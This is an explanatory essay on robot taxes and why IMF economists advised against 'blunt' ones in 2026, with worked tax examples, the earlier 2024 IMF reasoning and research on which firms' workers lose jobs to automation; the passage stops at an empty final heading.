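# The IMF's 2026 case against a general robot tax

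## What a robot tax is

A robot tax is a charge on a firm for using a machine or program to do work that a person did or would have done. Governments raise much of their money from wages, which machines don't earn, so proposals for such a tax tend to accompany worries about automation, the use of machines or software, including AI, to do tasks that people did. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments and advises them on economic policy. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2026, IMF economists Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) advised governments to avoid "blunt" robot taxes.

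A general robot tax applies to every firm that automates a task, regardless of the industry, the technology or what happens to the worker. A supermarket that installed self-service tills would owe the tax whether its cashiers lost their jobs, moved to the bakery counter or were about to retire anyway. A charge only on supermarkets for each self-service till would be a narrow robot tax.

The word "robot" in "robot tax" is misleading, because the tax can also cover software, such as a program that answers customers' calls. In manufacturing, "robot" usually means a robotic arm, as Brookings' *Tax not the robots* explains, and the international standard for industrial robots describes a reprogrammable manipulator that moves along three or more axes. Even in factories the term is hard to define, and researchers who wanted to count robots in a US Census Bureau survey of manufacturers had to test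 their definition on respondents first.

Writers also disagree about how much the phrase covers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define a robot tax by its purpose of restoring tax neutrality, which means that taxes don't affect the choice between a worker and a machine. The proposed forms they list include a levy on layoffs caused by automation, higher corporate tax rates, payroll tax reform and taxes on capital gains. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, use the term more narrowly, for a tax on owning or operating robots, such as a fixed sum per robot per year. They treat a tax on robot services sold to households, such as home cleaning, as a separate kind of tax. The narrow usage usefully separates robot taxes from taxes on profits, which affect a firm's decisions quite differently.

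### Taxes on a worker's wage

A hypothetical worker costs her employer 60,000 a year. The state receives 20,000 of this in income tax and social contributions, the compulsory payments by employees and employers that fund pensions and other benefits. She takes home the remaining 40,000.

Her effective tax rate is 20,000 divided by 60,000, or 33.3%. An effective tax rate is the share of a wage, or of an investment's return, that goes to tax after deductions and credits. Hers is close to the average in the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries. In 2025 that average was 35.1% of labour costs for a single worker without children on the average wage. Income tax accounted for 13.4 points, employee contributions for 8.1 and employer contributions for 13.5. Rates ranged from zero in Colombia, where the OECD does not count the compulsory pension and health payments as taxes, to 52.5%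 in Belgium. The rate in the United States was 30.0%.

The labour tax base is the total wages on which a state charges income tax, payroll tax and social contributions. In a country with a million workers like this one, taxes on that base raise 20 billion a year. In the United States, two thirds of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Wenger (2026) in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*. Displacement, the loss of a job or of paid tasks to a machine, shrinks the base unless the worker finds other work at similar pay.

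### Taxes on income from owning machines

When a machine takes over a worker's job, part of the money that used to be paid in wages may become capital income, which is income from owning things: profits, dividends, interest and capital gains. Most EU countries tax capital income at a lower rate than wages, according to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), so a shift from wages to profits reduces tax revenue as a share of the economy even if tax rates stay the same. If the state takes 33 of every 100 in wages and 20 of every 100 in profits, it loses 13 for each 100 that shifts from wages to profits.

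Economists divide the return on an investment into a normal return and economic rent. The normal return is the minimum the investment must earn to be worth making. If a firm spends 100,000 on a machine and could have earned 5% elsewhere at the same risk, the normal return is 5,000 a year. Anything above that is rent. If the machine earns 12,000 a year, 7,000 of that is rent. The firm might earn this rent because it holds a patent or has few competitors.

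The distinction matters because the two taxes affect the decision to invest differently. A tax that takes half the rent leaves the firm with 8,500, more than the 5,000 it needs, so it still buys the machine. If a tax cuts the return below 5,000, the firm doesn't buy it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing rents heavily where a government can identify them, and sparing the normal return in today's economy. They add that rents are hard to identify, since an unusually high profit may be the reward for a risk that happened to pay off.

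An immediate deduction can do much of this sorting. It lets a firm subtract the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase, instead of spreading the cost over the equipment's life. Suppose the tax on profits is 25%, and a firm buys a machine for 100,000 that brings in 105,000 a year later and then wears out. The deduction cuts this year's tax bill by 25,000, so the firm has put in only 75,000 after the tax saving. Next year it pays 26,250 in tax on the 105,000 and keeps 78,750, which is 5% more than it put in. This is the normal return, the same as it would earn without the tax. If it could deduct the 100,000 only in the second year, it would pay 1,250 in tax on its gain of 5,000 and earn 3.75%.

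The state does collect revenue from a more profitable machine. If the machine brings in 112,000, the tax is 28,000. The state gave up 25,000 a year earlier, which would have grown to 26,250 at 5%, so it comes out 1,750 ahead, which is 25% of the 7,000 of rent. Korinek and Lockwood give two conditions for this result. The firm must not also deduct the interest on its loans, and the state must give relief for losses at the same rate as it taxes gains. Governments find the second condition difficult to meet because a new company with no profits has nothing to deduct the machine from.

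A robot tax in the narrow sense makes no such distinction. Under a fixed charge of 6,000 a year on a machine, a firm that earns 5,000 a year from it would lose money, while a firm that earns 12,000 would pay the charge and keep using the machine.

### How a tax on profits differs

Suppose a machine could do the worker's job equally well for a total of 45,000 a year. Replacing her would add 15,000 to the firm's profit. A 25% tax on profits would take 3,750 of that and leave 11,250, so the firm would still gain by replacing her. At 60% it would keep 6,000, and it would gain something at any rate below 100%.

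*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms that automate more than is good for them collectively, makes the same point in algebra. If a firm's profit is π and the tax rate is t, the firm keeps (1 − t)π. The level of automation that maximizes π also maximizes (1 − t)π, because multiplying the profit from every option by the same positive number does not change their order. According to the paper, people in the policy debate often confuse this kind of tax with a robot tax, which is a charge per unit of automation and so directly affects the comparison between worker and machine. A charge of 20,000 a year would raise the cost of the machine from 45,000 to 65,000, and the firm would keep the worker at 60,000.

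Unlike the profit tax in the model, real profit taxes often require firms to deduct the cost of machines over several years, while letting them deduct wages at once. A higher tax rate then makes machines somewhat less attractive, but this applies to every machine a firm buys, including those that replace no workers.

### Who bears the cost

A legislature can decide which firm owes a tax, but it has less control over the tax's incidence, meaning who bears the cost in the end. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the taxpayer, who is legally liable, from whoever bears the cost once prices, wages and contracts have adjusted. If a supermarket chain owes 10,000 a year for each self-service till, it can pass the cost to customers by raising prices, pass it to its remaining staff by holding down their pay, or leave it with the owners by accepting a lower profit.

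Who bears the tax depends largely on who can go elsewhere. A chain whose competitors owe the same tax can raise prices without losing many customers, while a manufacturer competing with untaxed foreign firms cannot. Investors who can easily move their money abroad will not accept lower profits for long, so the burden then falls on customers and staff. Shoppers may therefore pay part of a robot tax through higher grocery prices, even if voters imagine it as a tax on factory owners. For some purposes that is acceptable. Faivre and Cen note that when a government taxes an activity to reduce it, the tax often works by raising prices, because customers then buy less.

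### Three aims, and how they conflict

Taxes can raise revenue, redistribute income or change behaviour, and advocates have proposed robot taxes for all three purposes. Tax Journal's *Robots, technological change and taxation* (2017) described Bill Gates's 2017 proposal as a way both to raise money for displaced workers and to slow automation.

One aim of a robot tax is to replace lost revenue. If the firm installs the 45,000 machine and the worker finds no other job, the state loses the 20,000 it collected on her wages and collects 3,750 more in tax on the firm's profit. A robot tax could fill the remaining gap, which is 16,250 minus any tax paid by the machine's makers and their staff.

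A separate aim of a robot tax is to slow the displacement of workers. The tax makes machines more expensive relative to workers, so firms replace fewer people or replace them later. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) observe in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that some advocates of taxes on AI want the whole sector to advance more slowly so that society has time to adjust. Korinek and Lockwood mention that a robot tax also gives companies more reason to develop tools that make workers more productive.

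Advocates may also want to share the gains. The 15,000 the firm saves goes first to its owners, and the state can take part of it to fund cash payments or public services. A robot tax is only one way to do this. Dynan and colleagues discuss higher taxes on capital and public ownership of companies for the same purpose.

A single charge cannot fully serve all three aims. The table compares what happens to a worker when the machine that could replace her costs 45,000 a year and when it costs 30,000.

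| Yearly charge on the machine | Machine costs 45,000 | Machine costs 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Firm replaces her; charge raises 0 | Firm replaces her; charge raises 0 |
| 10,000 | Firm replaces her; charge raises 10,000 | Firm replaces her; charge raises 10,000 |
| 20,000 | Firm keeps her; charge raises 0 | Firm replaces her; charge raises 20,000 |
| 35,000 | Firm keeps her; charge raises 0 | Firm keeps her; charge raises 0 |

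The firm compares the charge with what it would save by replacing the worker, which is 15,000 with the more expensive machine and 30,000 with the cheaper one. A charge of 20,000 on the cheaper machine recovers all the tax the worker used to pay, but the firm still replaces her. The same charge on the more expensive machine exceeds the saving, so the firm keeps her and the charge raises no revenue. No charge on the more expensive machine could recover the full 20,000, because the firm would keep her if the charge were above 15,000.

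Although a robot tax that stops a firm from replacing a worker raises no money itself, it preserves the 20,000 she pays in tax. That is enough if the only aim is to protect the revenue from her wage. But the robot tax provides no money for people who lose their jobs for other reasons, and there is no gain to share, because the firm has given up the 15,000 it would have saved.

Across a whole economy, the same conflict is a matter of degree. Revenue is the tax rate multiplied by the amount of automation that remains, which falls as the rate rises. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) shows this in a model where firms choose how much to automate. In that model, a high rate can change firms' behaviour a great deal while raising little revenue, and it raises none if firms stop automating entirely.

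How soon a government would reach this limit is an empirical question, and at moderate rates it may be some way off. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a levy on the revenue that AI companies earn in a country. The levy leads them to supply less AI there, which shrinks the tax base, but the money collected still rises with the rate over the whole range simulated. However, that levy falls on AI sales in general, so a company that sells a little less AI still owes tax on the rest. A charge on replacing a particular worker is more abrupt, because a firm that keeps the worker owes nothing.

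## What the IMF economists wrote and why

The advice to avoid blunt robot taxes takes up part of one sentence in a note of almost 30 pages, and the authors do not explain it. Readers have to piece together the likely reasons from the surrounding sentences, a longer paper that some of the same economists published in 2024, and statements by the IMF's Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, in October 2026.

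### The workshop behind the note

Eleven IMF staff members wrote the note, with Natalia Tamirisa as lead author and guidance from Era Dabla-Norris, a deputy director of the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department. It came out on 3 April 2026, according to the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Under the note's disclaimer, the views in it are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management, so the sentence on robot taxes is advice from IMF economists and not IMF policy.

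Barhoumi and colleagues were summarising a workshop that the IMF organised with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at the University of Virginia and held on 10 and 11 December 2025. Anton Korinek, who heads EconTAI, also co-wrote *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. On the first day, researchers gave talks on AI progress, growth, competition and jobs. Anh Nguyen of the IMF spoke about fiscal policy, presenting work with Dabla-Norris and Daniel Garcia-Macia. All three had worked on the 2024 paper.

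The second day was a closed-door exercise for about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the US Federal Reserve Board and RAND, a policy research institute. The participants split into six groups, each with a scenario and a few topics to consider. In one session they worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing, and in the next they assumed that governments responded in ways the participants thought likely or important.

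The organisers wrote two scenarios with the Windfall Trust, an organisation that also helped run the exercise. Both scenarios assume that AI matches human experts within five years and that by the early 2030s it can technically do most mental and physical work. The organisers took this pace from the forecasts of the heads of leading AI companies, which were much faster than the median economic forecast. The scenarios differ only in how quickly societies put the technology to use:

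- In "baseline diffusion", adoption is slow and uneven. Many countries pass restrictive rules and protect jobs, licensing requirements hold AI back in services, and safety standards hold robots back in factories and mines. In 2027 investors begin to doubt the AI companies' projections.
- In "runaway diffusion", AI spreads quickly through almost every industry with little regulation. A few large companies dominate, robots build more robots, and some firms operate with few employees or none.

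Participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not who said it. The note therefore does not record who opposed robot taxes or whether anyone defended them. It also contains no estimate of what a robot tax would raise or cost. The organisers meant the exercise to generate ideas, so the advice on robot taxes is a judgement reached through discussion rather than calculation.

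### The paragraph on taxes

The advice comes at the end of a six-sentence paragraph about government revenue. The paragraph opens with the claim that tax systems will have to adapt because the labour tax base will shrink.

The second sentence gives the reason, which is that fewer jobs and lower total wages mean less income tax, especially if AI spreads quickly. The economists expect a loss even if the people who keep their jobs earn more. In the earlier example, a country has a million workers who each pay 20,000 in tax on labour costs of 60,000. If 200,000 of them lost their jobs, the state would lose 4 billion a year. Labour costs for the remaining 800,000 would have to rise by a quarter, to 75,000 each, to make up for it at the same effective tax rate.

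In the third sentence the authors consider raising corporate income tax and conclude that it may replace only part of the loss, because capital can move abroad, a few firms dominate the market, and countries compete for investment by keeping taxes low. They do not explain how market dominance weakens the tax, but elsewhere in the note they expect the economic rents from AI to go mostly to a small number of firms and countries, which would put much of the profit out of other governments' reach.

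According to the fourth sentence, the problem is worst under runaway diffusion and in countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad. When a firm in such a country replaces a worker with a foreign company's software, the state loses the tax on her wages, and any tax on the software company's profit may go to another government.

The IMF economists conclude that tax systems should capture more economic rent while distorting investment decisions as little as possible, and that tax authorities should use AI to do their work better.

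The last sentence lists three measures that the authors call "important across scenarios": avoiding blunt "robot taxes"; strengthening taxes on individuals' capital income, with safeguards against people shifting income out of the tax's reach; and using AI to improve compliance and enforcement.

The most plausible reason for the advice in the sixth sentence is in the fifth. A fixed charge on each machine falls on the normal return as well as on rent, so it captures rent poorly and can discourage investment. This is an inference, because the economists state the general aim and then list the measures without explaining how the two are connected.

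### The meaning of "blunt"

The authors do not define "blunt". They may be rejecting only robot taxes that are blunt, or they may think all robot taxes are. Their objection covers a general robot tax on either reading, since the tax applies whatever happens to the worker. It covers a narrower charge, such as a temporary levy on firms that lay off staff when they automate, only if they think all robot taxes are blunt.

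The economists clearly accept other taxes on the gains from automation. The same paragraph recommends taxing rents and capital income, and a summary table in the note lists a "shift toward capital and rent taxation" among AI's consequences for fiscal policy. The note does not discuss a tax on AI services or a compute tax, which is a tax on the chips, data-centre capacity or processing used to run AI.

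Such taxes may have come up at the workshop. Bloomberg reported on the exercise in July 2026, and InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026) relayed the story in Ukrainian. In that version, experts' options for replacing lost revenue include separate taxes on AI use or computing power, higher taxes on wealth, luxury goods and consumption, and a review of corporate taxation. Of these, only corporate taxation appears in the note.

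This is weak evidence of what the participants favoured. InternetUA took the story from another Ukrainian website, not from Bloomberg, and it attributes the list to "experts" without saying that they attended the workshop. Even if they did, participants in the second session were asked for likely responses as well as important ones, so a tax could be on the list without anyone having recommended it.

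The note's section on jobs contains another objection, which applies even to some robot taxes that might not count as "blunt". Barhoumi and colleagues write there that governments should help workers move into new work instead of trying to impede the adoption of technology. They suggest retraining, better job matching and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. They cite a forthcoming paper by Dabla-Norris, Garcia-Macia and Nguyen in support. The objection applies to any robot tax meant to slow displacement, however carefully designed. It is weaker against a tax meant only to raise money, if the tax has little effect on how much firms automate.

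The authors favor AI adoption throughout the note. They expect weaker growth where AI spreads slowly, and they suggest that governments may need to help small businesses and state-owned companies adopt it. They worry that countries with little capacity to adapt could get stuck with slow adoption, weak growth and a shrinking tax base.

They are less confident about the help for workers. They warn that few people may take up the support, that schemes can be complicated to run, and that some workers feel stigma in using them. In a footnote, they report that participants doubted retraining would work if the jobs people retrain for are disappearing too. If automation spreads through many industries at once, they expect governments may have to provide broader income support, and in extreme cases something like a universal basic income. That would cost far more than retraining, so the case for direct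 help to workers depends on raising enough revenue from other taxes.

### The reasons in the 2024 paper

Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues gave a much fuller explanation in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, an IMF staff discussion note published in June 2024. The note belongs to a series meant to encourage debate and carries a similar disclaimer. Nguyen co-wrote both documents. Dabla-Norris led the earlier one with Ruud de Mooij and guided the later one. Barhoumi and colleagues cite the 2024 note as previous IMF work on AI, but not in their paragraph on taxes. It is reasonable to suppose they had the same reasons in mind, though they do not confirm it.

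The 2024 paper is mainly about a special tax on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), but much of its reasoning also applies to robots and other automation. It starts from production efficiency, a state in which the economy cannot make more of one thing without making less of another. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government should preserve production efficiency even when it has to rely on taxes that distort other choices. Brollo and colleagues infer that investments that only just break even should be taxed at the same rate whatever kind of capital they buy, which rules out a special tax on AI or robots.

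If a worker costs 60,000 a year and a machine could do her job for 45,000, a charge of 20,000 on the machine makes it cheaper for the firm to keep her. The economy then uses 15,000 more in resources than the work requires. This reasoning assumes that she could do something else of value, and much of the debate is about what happens when she can't.

Brollo and colleagues write that a tax on automation can make the economy work better for a while when technology changes quickly and workers need a long time to find new jobs. In those conditions, a firm that automates imposes losses on workers that it does not bear itself, and the damage is greater if unemployed people cannot borrow to get through the transition. But they cite research by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi in which this argument fails in the long run. They also note that an automation tax is the best remedy only if something prevents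 a government from changing its general taxes on capital and labour. A government that can change them freely could achieve the same effect by taxing capital more heavily relative to labour.

Another argument for the tax is that it can reduce wage inequality by protecting the pay of workers whom machines would replace. The authors cite an estimate by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning that the best tax for this purpose would be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's price. They object that robots have mostly replaced workers in the middle of the pay scale. Protecting those workers narrows their gap with the best paid but widens their gap with the worst paid. Generative AI's effects across the pay scale could be even more varied, so the same reasoning might support a subsidy as easily as a tax.

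Brollo and colleagues then tested a temporary automation tax in a simulation of a whole economy. They compared it with a wage tax as a way to fund unemployment benefits while workers adjust. The automation tax made machines more expensive, so firms replaced fewer workers and unemployment rose less. But productivity was also lower, as were average wages over the 15 years they measured. The automation tax left people worse off overall when losing a job to automation harmed workers only moderately, but better off when the harm was severe, even if the government placed no value on redistributing income. They conclude that the case for taxing generative AI grows stronger if it disrupts work faster and more deeply than past automation did.

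Despite this result, they advise against the tax, and practical problems seem to be the deciding reason. To tax machines that displace workers, a government must first identify them. Tax codes usually sort equipment by features such as how long it lasts, which reveals little about whether it replaces workers or helps them. If similar assets are taxed at different rates, firms have a reason to relabel the heavily taxed ones. A firm could also escape the tax by moving or producing its AI abroad, because AI does not have to run in the country where it is used. After listing these problems, the economists write that they "therefore" do not recommend a specific tax on generative AI. They add in their conclusions that such a tax could hold back productivity, including in work where AI makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

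The IMF economists recommend changing existing taxes instead of introducing a robot tax. Some countries, including Germany and the United States, tax purchases of software and computer hardware more lightly than buildings, which encourages firms to automate. They suggest that these countries reconsider those advantages. They acknowledge that this would not fully solve the problem of distinguishing software that replaces workers from software that helps them, since both would lose the tax advantage. But a government can withdraw a tax break using categories already in its tax code, whereas a robot tax needs a new definition that firms will try to avoid.

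They also consider a tax on layoffs, which would make firms pay towards the benefits their former staff receive. Such a tax avoids having to define a robot, but they warn that it can discourage hiring and lower productivity. To raise revenue, they prefer stronger taxes on capital income, including a supplementary tax on excess profits in every industry. Dabla-Norris put this argument more simply when the paper came out, saying that countries could strengthen the taxes they already have "instead of adding on new taxes" that might do more harm than good if badly designed (The National, 2024).

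The 2026 note's advice is hard to reconcile with the 2024 simulation, in which a temporary automation tax improved welfare under a condition that the displacement in the note's runaway scenario would plausibly meet. The note advises against blunt robot taxes in both scenarios and does not mention the simulation. Its authors may have thought that the practical problems outweigh any benefit, especially since they expect firms to move between countries more easily under runaway diffusion. They may also have meant "blunt" to exclude a temporary tax like the one in the simulation, but the note does not make clear which explanation is right.

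### IMF statements in October and November 2026

Georgieva told the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 12 October that AI was a "slow-moving tsunami". She warned that it could tilt the economy from labour toward capital, according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). Three days later, in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), she advised governments to review their budget plans because AI could "erode the tax base". In her advice on jobs, she wrote that tax systems should neither favour nor impede automation excessively.

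Georgieva's principle does not by itself rule out a robot tax. A heavy robot tax would violate it, but so would a tax system that strongly encourages firms to replace workers. In a country with such a system, a modest robot tax might bring the overall treatment of machines and workers closer to what she recommends. People on both sides of the debate could therefore accept her principle as a goal.

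She wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, although IMF research on Asia and the Pacific had found that employers' demand had fallen by about 10% in occupations highly exposed to AI. If she was right, the costly displacement that could justify a temporary automation tax in the 2024 simulation had not arrived by October 2026. But she also expected the nature of work to change faster, so that displacement could still arrive.

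That month, the IMF's official *Fiscal Monitor* report supported letting firms deduct investment costs immediately while still taxing rents, according to Lawder's Reuters article *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue* (2026). A panel in Bangkok the same month debated whether taxes on chips, computing power or AI services might protect jobs but slow the growth of productivity and wages, according to bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026).

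On 7 November, Mann (2026) reported in the Rio Times article *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* that the IMF was not proposing an AI tax but wanted tax systems to adapt because AI might shrink taxable income. This matches the April note and Georgieva's October article. In late November, the selected publications on the IMF's AI page included none from that month on tax. Mann's article is therefore evidence that the IMF's position had not changed, but not that the IMF had new reasons for it.

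### The argument in five premises

Together, these documents support an argument with five premises. The table shows where each one comes from.

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Governments would struggle to identify the machines that replace workers. | Brollo and colleagues state it. It does not appear in the 2026 note. |
| Taxing machines reduces output. | Brollo and colleagues state it, with an exception for severe disruption. Barhoumi and colleagues state only the general aim of not distorting investment. |
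| If the tax code favours machines, removing the bias is better than offsetting it with a robot tax. | Inferred from the recommendations of Brollo and colleagues. Georgieva states the goal of balance but not the method. |
| Other taxes are a better way to raise the revenue. | Barhoumi and colleagues and Brollo and colleagues both recommend other taxes. |
| Helping displaced workers directly is better than slowing automation. | Barhoumi and colleagues state it. |

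The argument needs this many premises because people want a robot tax for different reasons. Some want to replace lost revenue and are willing to lose some output to do it, so the argument must show that another tax would raise the same money with less loss of output. Others mainly want to protect workers, so it must also show that retraining or income support would protect them better.

The premise about bias in the tax code answers a subtler argument for a robot tax, which is that it could restore tax neutrality. If a tax break makes a machine 3,000 a year cheaper than it would be without any taxes, a robot tax of 3,000 would cancel the advantage. Brollo and colleagues recommend reconsidering such tax breaks and oppose a special tax on AI, but they do not directly compare abolishing the break with offsetting it. One argument for abolishing the break is that a robot tax would also fall on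 machines that never received it, while software outside the legal definition of a robot would keep its advantage. However, this argument assumes that a legislature is willing to abolish the break.

The evidence on revenue is also incomplete. The simulation in the 2024 paper compares an automation tax with a tax on wages, but both groups of IMF economists prefer taxes on rents and capital income. They support that preference with theory and with data on how unequally capital income is distributed. Neither document estimates how much revenue a robot tax would raise, or how much each tax would reduce output while raising the same revenue.

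How much each premise matters depends on how badly AI disrupts work. If displaced workers find new jobs fairly easily, the loss of output is a strong objection on its own, and the 2024 simulation supports it. If they don't, a temporary automation tax does better than a tax on wages in the same simulation. The case against the tax then depends mostly on whether governments have better ways to raise money and support workers, and on whether they can tell which machines replace people.

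## Separating machines that replace workers from machines that help them

No document records whom a firm would have employed if it hadn't bought a machine, though payroll records may show what a person did before the purchase. In 2024, Brollo and colleagues advised against a special tax on generative AI, partly because machines that replace workers are difficult to identify in practice.

Even a tax authority that knew everything about a firm would have to decide what counts as replacement. Barhoumi and colleagues' section on jobs illustrates this problem, though not in connection with tax, with two examples from research by David Autor and Neil Thompson. Satellite navigation takes over the most skilled part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets. More people can then do the job, so employment rises while wages stagnate or fall. Proofreading software takes over routine work, so the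 work that remains requires more expertise and pays better, but there are fewer jobs. A law that defined replacement as a loss of jobs would tax the proofreading software but not the navigation system, even though navigation holds down drivers' pay.

### Three possible triggers

A tax authority cannot directly observe whether a machine has replaced workers, so a law would need a trigger for the tax, a fact that the authority can check and that usually accompanies replacement.

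Ownership of a particular kind of machine is the easiest tax trigger to check. The government lists the taxable machines, and a firm owes a fixed sum for each one it owns. But the same machine can replace workers in one firm and help them in another. One car factory may use a robotic arm to replace its welders, while another uses an identical arm to make parts it used to import. Both would owe the same amount. The tax would also miss automation by firms that own no listed machines, such as a company that answers customers' calls with rented software and owns only the computers it already had.

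A government could instead tax firms that cut staff within, say, two years of buying a machine. This is closer to the harm that worries people, but a cut that follows a purchase may have another cause. If a furniture maker bought a cutting robot and then laid off workers because it lost its largest customer, it would owe the tax even though the robot didn't cause the layoffs. Other firms could avoid the tax by dismissing people before the purchase or after the two years were up. A longer period would cover more of the delayed cuts, but also more of the unrelated ones.

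A tax triggered by having few workers relative to sales doesn't require anyone to identify a machine. Suppose a firm owes the tax when it has less than one worker per 500,000 of sales. A fuel wholesaler with 20 staff and sales of 50 million has one worker per 2.5 million, so it owes the tax even if it has automated nothing. A care home with 40 staff and sales of 2 million has one worker per 50,000. If it replaced ten of them with machines, it would have one worker per 67,000 and still owe nothing.

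Comparing each firm with others in its industry would remove the worst of these errors, but it would still penalise a firm that contracts out its cleaning and accounts, because the contractors' staff are not on its payroll. A software company could also lower its tax bill by buying a cleaning business and counting the cleaners as its own employees.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the three triggers to cases where people disagree about whether a machine has replaced anyone, or where the affected worker is hard to find.

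| Case | Owning a listed machine | Cutting staff after buying a machine | Having few workers relative to sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet | Firm owes tax only if the list includes office software | Firm owes tax if it then dismisses clerks | Depends on the firm's industry more than on the spreadsheet |
| An AI assistant lets ten people do the work of twelve, and two leavers are not replaced | Firm owes nothing if it rents the assistant | Firm owes nothing if only dismissals count | Firm owes tax only if it was already near the threshold |
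| A new firm that never employed anyone | Firm owes nothing if it rents its software | Firm owes nothing | Firm owes tax |
| A firm buys AI, grows and hires, while a rival shrinks | Growing firm owes tax if it owns the system | Neither firm owes tax | Growing firm may owe tax |

A spreadsheet does arithmetic that clerks used to do by hand, so it automates work just as a program that answers calls does. One firm may use it to manage with fewer clerks, while another may use it to let its accountants compare twenty budgets when they once had time for only one. After decades of spreadsheet use, it isn't useful to ask who would otherwise do the sums, because few firms would pay people to do them all. A legislature would probably exempt ordinary office software, but software makers now build AI into the same programs, so the exemption could cover the AI as well.

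The AI assistant is harder to classify because it both helps and replaces people. Suppose an insurer has twelve people handling claims, and the assistant takes over a sixth of each person's work. Ten people can now handle the same number of claims, each dealing with 20% more than before. Two employees then leave for better jobs, and the insurer does not replace them. It has dismissed nobody, and the ten who remain may like the assistant. The two applicants it would have hired lose out, but they cannot know this, and the tax authority cannot identify them.

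A tax triggered by a fall in staff numbers, including through voluntary departures, would apply to the insurer. It would also apply to a village shop that doesn't replace a retiring assistant because it has fewer customers.

The new firm might be a translation agency whose owner runs it alone with rented AI. It wins customers from an older agency with 20 translators, some of whom lose their jobs. The new agency has no former staff to count and no earlier staffing levels to compare. Only the trigger based on sales would apply to it, and that trigger would treat it like a business that had always needed only one person. This case could become common if AI spreads quickly. Barhoumi and colleagues expect the costs of displacement to fall on existing workers during the transition, while productivity gains go mainly to new entrants and firms that use AI heavily.

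### Who loses work when a firm automates

Research on industrial robots suggests that the fourth case, the growing firm with a shrinking rival, has been common in manufacturing. In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Koch, Manuylov and Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare changes at firms that bought robots with changes at firms that did not. Because firms that were already performing better were more likely to buy robots, they gave more weight to firms without robots that had resembled the buyers beforehand.

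*Robots and firms*, the economists' own summary on VoxEU, reports that robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years at the firms that bought them. Employment at those firms rose by about 10% and the average wage did not change, while labour's share of costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Firms without robots lost a significant number of jobs. The estimates imply that these firms lose 10% of their jobs when robot users gain enough of the market.

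On these figures, a firm that raises employment by 10% and output by 20% to 25% has 8% to 12% fewer workers per unit of output. It would therefore come closer to triggering a tax based on low staffing relative to sales, even though it was hiring. A rival that cut staff and sales by the same proportion would keep the same ratio.

Later American data show a similar division. *Robots and Work*, a study of US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, found that employment at plants that adopted robots rose by about 15% relative to others in the same industry and local labour market, while plants without robots lost jobs. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out across each industry. Dizikes reports that research co-authored by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu found a similar pattern in France, where manufacturers that were quick to use robots tended to add workers and job losses were concentrated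 at slower firms.

The size of the gains at adopters is less certain than the pattern. If one factory grows from 100 workers to 105 while its rival shrinks from 100 to 95, total employment is unchanged, but comparing the two shows a gain of 10 percentage points because the comparison counts the rival's loss as part of the gain. A surge in orders can also lead a firm to buy robots and hire people at the same time, in which case the robots did not cause all the hiring. Giving more weight to similar firms helps correct for differences that existed before the purchase, but it helps less with a surge that occurs at the same time as the purchase. Adopters do not always grow, and the literature review in *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups* includes some studies in which automation was associated with lower employment.

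A study of whole areas counts both sides, because it includes the rivals and the local businesses where their workers used to spend money. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots through each industry nationally. The most exposed zones had followed similar trends to other zones before 1990, and the effect of robots was distinct from the effects of Chinese and Mexican imports, offshoring and other computer equipment.

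*Robots and Jobs* (2020), the published version, found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT's Sloan business school put the loss at about 400,000 jobs, and Dizikes put it at more than three jobs per robot.

The Spanish and American results are compatible, since jobs can grow at the firms with robots while falling in the area as a whole. They don't establish how large the total loss usually is. The study of commuting zones covers years only up to 2007, and the later study of US plants found almost no net effect within industries. But researchers have found in Spain, France and the United States that many of the workers who lose out are at firms that did not automate.

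A tax triggered by staff cuts at the firm with the machine would miss layoffs at its rivals. Advocates could reply that the robot user caused those layoffs and should pay for them. But a furniture maker also causes layoffs at its rivals when it designs a better chair or finds cheaper wood. A government that taxed one of these advantages would need a reason to single it out, and a rival's payroll records would not show which advantage had drawn its customers away.

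All of this research concerns industrial robots, mostly before generative AI was widely used. A robot is expensive and stays in one factory, while a small firm can rent an AI system within minutes, so rivals may catch up sooner and lose fewer customers. Barhoumi and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 as early evidence that firms are starting to gain from AI, though its use remains uneven. The robot studies also found gains at the firms that used the technology, but such gains don't show what happens to workers at other firms.

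### Rough lines and imperfect proxies

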